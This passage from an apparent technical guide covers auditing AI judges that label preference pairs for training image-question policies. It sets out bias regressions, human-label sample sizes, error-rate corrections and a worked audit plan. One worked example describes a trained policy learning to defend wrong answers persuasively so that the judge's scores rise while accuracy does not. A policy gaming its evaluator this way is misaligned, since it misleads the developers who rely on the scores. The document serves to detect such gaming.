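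$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + u_{\text{models}} + u_{\text{question}}.$$

Each $x_k$ is the difference between answers A and B in one feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations. The fixed effects $\beta_k$ apply to every pair. The random effects $u$ account for differences in win rate between models and for differences between kinds of question, so that $\beta$ for length isn't inflated when a good model also writes long answers. If $\beta$ for length is 0.4 and everything else is equal, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than the other wins 60% of the time.

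Fitting the same regression to a judge's labels and to people's labels shows where the judge departs from people. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points with people and by 12.8 with the judge Skywork-Critic-70B. People had no reliable preference about length, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. Some of the difference may arise only because people were less consistent, since noisy labels pull all the estimated effects towards zero.

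The estimates are correlations. To test for an effect directly, Hou and colleagues edited the citations in a smaller dataset and found that wrong publication years and scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to choose the edited answer. An auditor of image labels could similarly run a regression on length, position and the number of objects mentioned, then edit whichever feature stood out.

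### How many human labels an audit needs

Swapping answers, blanking images and predicting labels from style need only computing time. Human labels become necessary when a developer wants to know whether the judge is wrong more often on one kind of pair than on another. Suppose its accuracy is $p_1$ where the more detailed answer is better and $p_2$ where it is worse, and that a share $s$ of the labelled pairs are of the first kind. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of labels is roughly

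$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{s}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{1-s}\right].$$

| Accuracy on the two kinds of pair | Labels, equal numbers of each kind | Labels, 80% of the first kind |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 118 | 228 |
| 85% and 75% | 494 | 860 |
| 82.5% and 77.5% | 2,000 | 3,300 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. A few dozen labels would be enough to detect a gap as large as the 59 points that Zou and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, but detecting a five-point bias, which GRPO could easily amplify, takes thousands. The last column is more realistic, because nobody knows which kind a pair is until someone has labelled it. Comparing two judges on the same pairs takes fewer labels. Soumik estimated that 400 pairs could be enough to detect differences of four to five points between ways of prompting a judge.

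When the aim is to measure the quality of the policy's answers, a judge can make the human labels go further. Let people label a random $n$ of the answers while the judge scores all $N$. An estimate of the average human score is then

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar j_N - \bar j_n),$$

where $\bar h_n$ is the average human score on the labelled answers, and $\bar j_n$ and $\bar j_N$ are the judge's averages on the labelled answers and on all of them. The term in brackets corrects for the labelled sample being slightly easier or harder than the rest. A judge that overrates everything by the same amount does no harm here, because the overrating cancels.

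With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large $N$, $n$ labels are as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels used without the judge, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that the gain becomes worthwhile at about $\rho^2 = 0.4$, where 300 labels are as informative as about 450 without the judge. Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of answer on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly. If the judge's errors vary twice as much on counting questions as on equally common colour questions, the counting questions should get two thirds of the labels.

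### Choosing a reference judge

After training, a developer needs an evaluator that did not supply the training signal. Choosing one from a different model family is a sensible start, because Bhatnagar found that automatic judges overrate images that a similar evaluator helped to produce. It isn't sufficient, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A more direct check is to collect wrong answers that the training judge accepted and count how many the new evaluator also accepts. If it accepts most of them, it will probably miss many of the errors that training rewarded.

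A judge's good result on a public benchmark is weak evidence that it is the right choice. *Reliability without Validity* found that some of its 21 judges moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. Giving the judge a human-written reference answer makes it less dependent on its own reading of the image. Repeating the evaluation with another judge also helps. *KnowVis* replaced its usual judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5, and the two best image generators stayed the same. Such agreement supports the ranking, but it would also occur if all the judges shared a bias.

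The reference judge's own error rates can be corrected for. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them on a set of human-labelled answers. If the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, and a true share $\theta$ of the answers is correct, it will accept a share $a = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$ of them all. Solving for the true share gives

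$$\theta = \frac{a+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The correction fails if training changes the judge's error rates. Suppose 60% of the starting model's answers are correct, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$. The judge accepts 62%, and the formula recovers 60%. Training then leaves the accuracy at 60% but teaches the policy to defend its wrong answers more persuasively, so $q_0$ falls to 0.6 and the judge accepts 70%. With the old error rates, the formula now gives an accuracy of 71%, a false improvement of 11 points. With error rates measured on the trained policy's own answers, it gives 60%. The human labels should therefore include answers from after training.

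### A worked audit plan

A hypothetical developer has 20,000 photographs, each with one question and two answers written by different models. An AI judge labelled one answer in each pair as better, and the developer used DPO to train a policy on these labelled pairs. The developer has kept the starting model, set aside 1,000 new questions, and can pay for about 3,500 human judgements. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and a developer should set thresholds before seeing any results.

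| Test | Data needed | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge:** swap the two answers | 500 pairs, no human labels | More than 5% of choices change, mostly in favour of one position | Biases that move with the answer, such as length |
| **Judge:** use a black image, then an unrelated one | 500 pairs, no human labels | Most choices stay the same even where the answers differ only in visual facts | Neglect of the image where the text already settles the choice |
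| **Judge:** plant one visual error in a correct answer | 300 answers checked by a person | The judge prefers the flawed version or calls a tie in over 10% of pairs | Judges that recognise the editing style |
| **Labels:** predict them from length and authorship | All 20,000 pairs | The prediction is about as accurate as a reward model with images | Whether the cue reflects bias or real quality |
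| **Labels:** compare with human labels | 860 random pairs | Accuracy is 10 points lower where the more detailed answer is worse | Biases that people share |
| **Policy:** ask one question about two photographs | 300 questions, each with a second photograph that has a different answer | More identical answers to both than before training | The cause, which may be poor vision |
| **Policy:** compare answers from before and after training | 1,000 new questions, 2,000 human checks | The judge's scores rise but the share of correct answers doesn't | Faults on kinds of question not in the sample |
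| **Policy:** track length and claims per answer | Saved versions from throughout training | Either keeps rising after accuracy levels off | Features that nobody thought to track |

The tests of the judge come first because they require few resources and can prevent a bad training run. The black-image test uses answers that differ only in visual facts because the text often determines the choice in ordinary pairs, which also limits the image reliance score. The planted errors are purely visual, like those of Park and colleagues.

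The two label tests are most useful together. If length and authorship predict 78% of the judge's labels but 62% of people's labels on the same 860 pairs, the judge relies more than people do on these cues or on something correlated with them. If the figures were 78% and 77%, the labels would more likely be predictable because of how the developer produced the answers, or because the judge and people share a bias, and changing the judge would help little.

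The number of questions needed for the before-and-after comparison depends on how many answers change. If training changes 8% of all answers from wrong to right and 12% from right to wrong, accuracy falls by four points, and detecting that drop takes about 970 questions by the same standard as before. Reviewers should see the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. They should check both models' answers to every question, so that failures from before training aren't counted as new, which can happen with the newly rewarded failure rate.

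For a video dataset, an auditor could replace the second photograph with a clip edited to change the order of events and therefore the right answer. That would be a stricter test than the video shortcut score, which uses shuffled frames that may leave the question with no right answer.

A clear fault in the trained policy could come from the judge's labels, DPO or the starting model. To test whether the labels caused it, the developer could train two more copies of the starting model on the 860 pairs that people labelled, one with the judge's labels and one with people's, so that only the labels differ. With so few pairs the effect may be small, so each version would need several runs with different random seeds.
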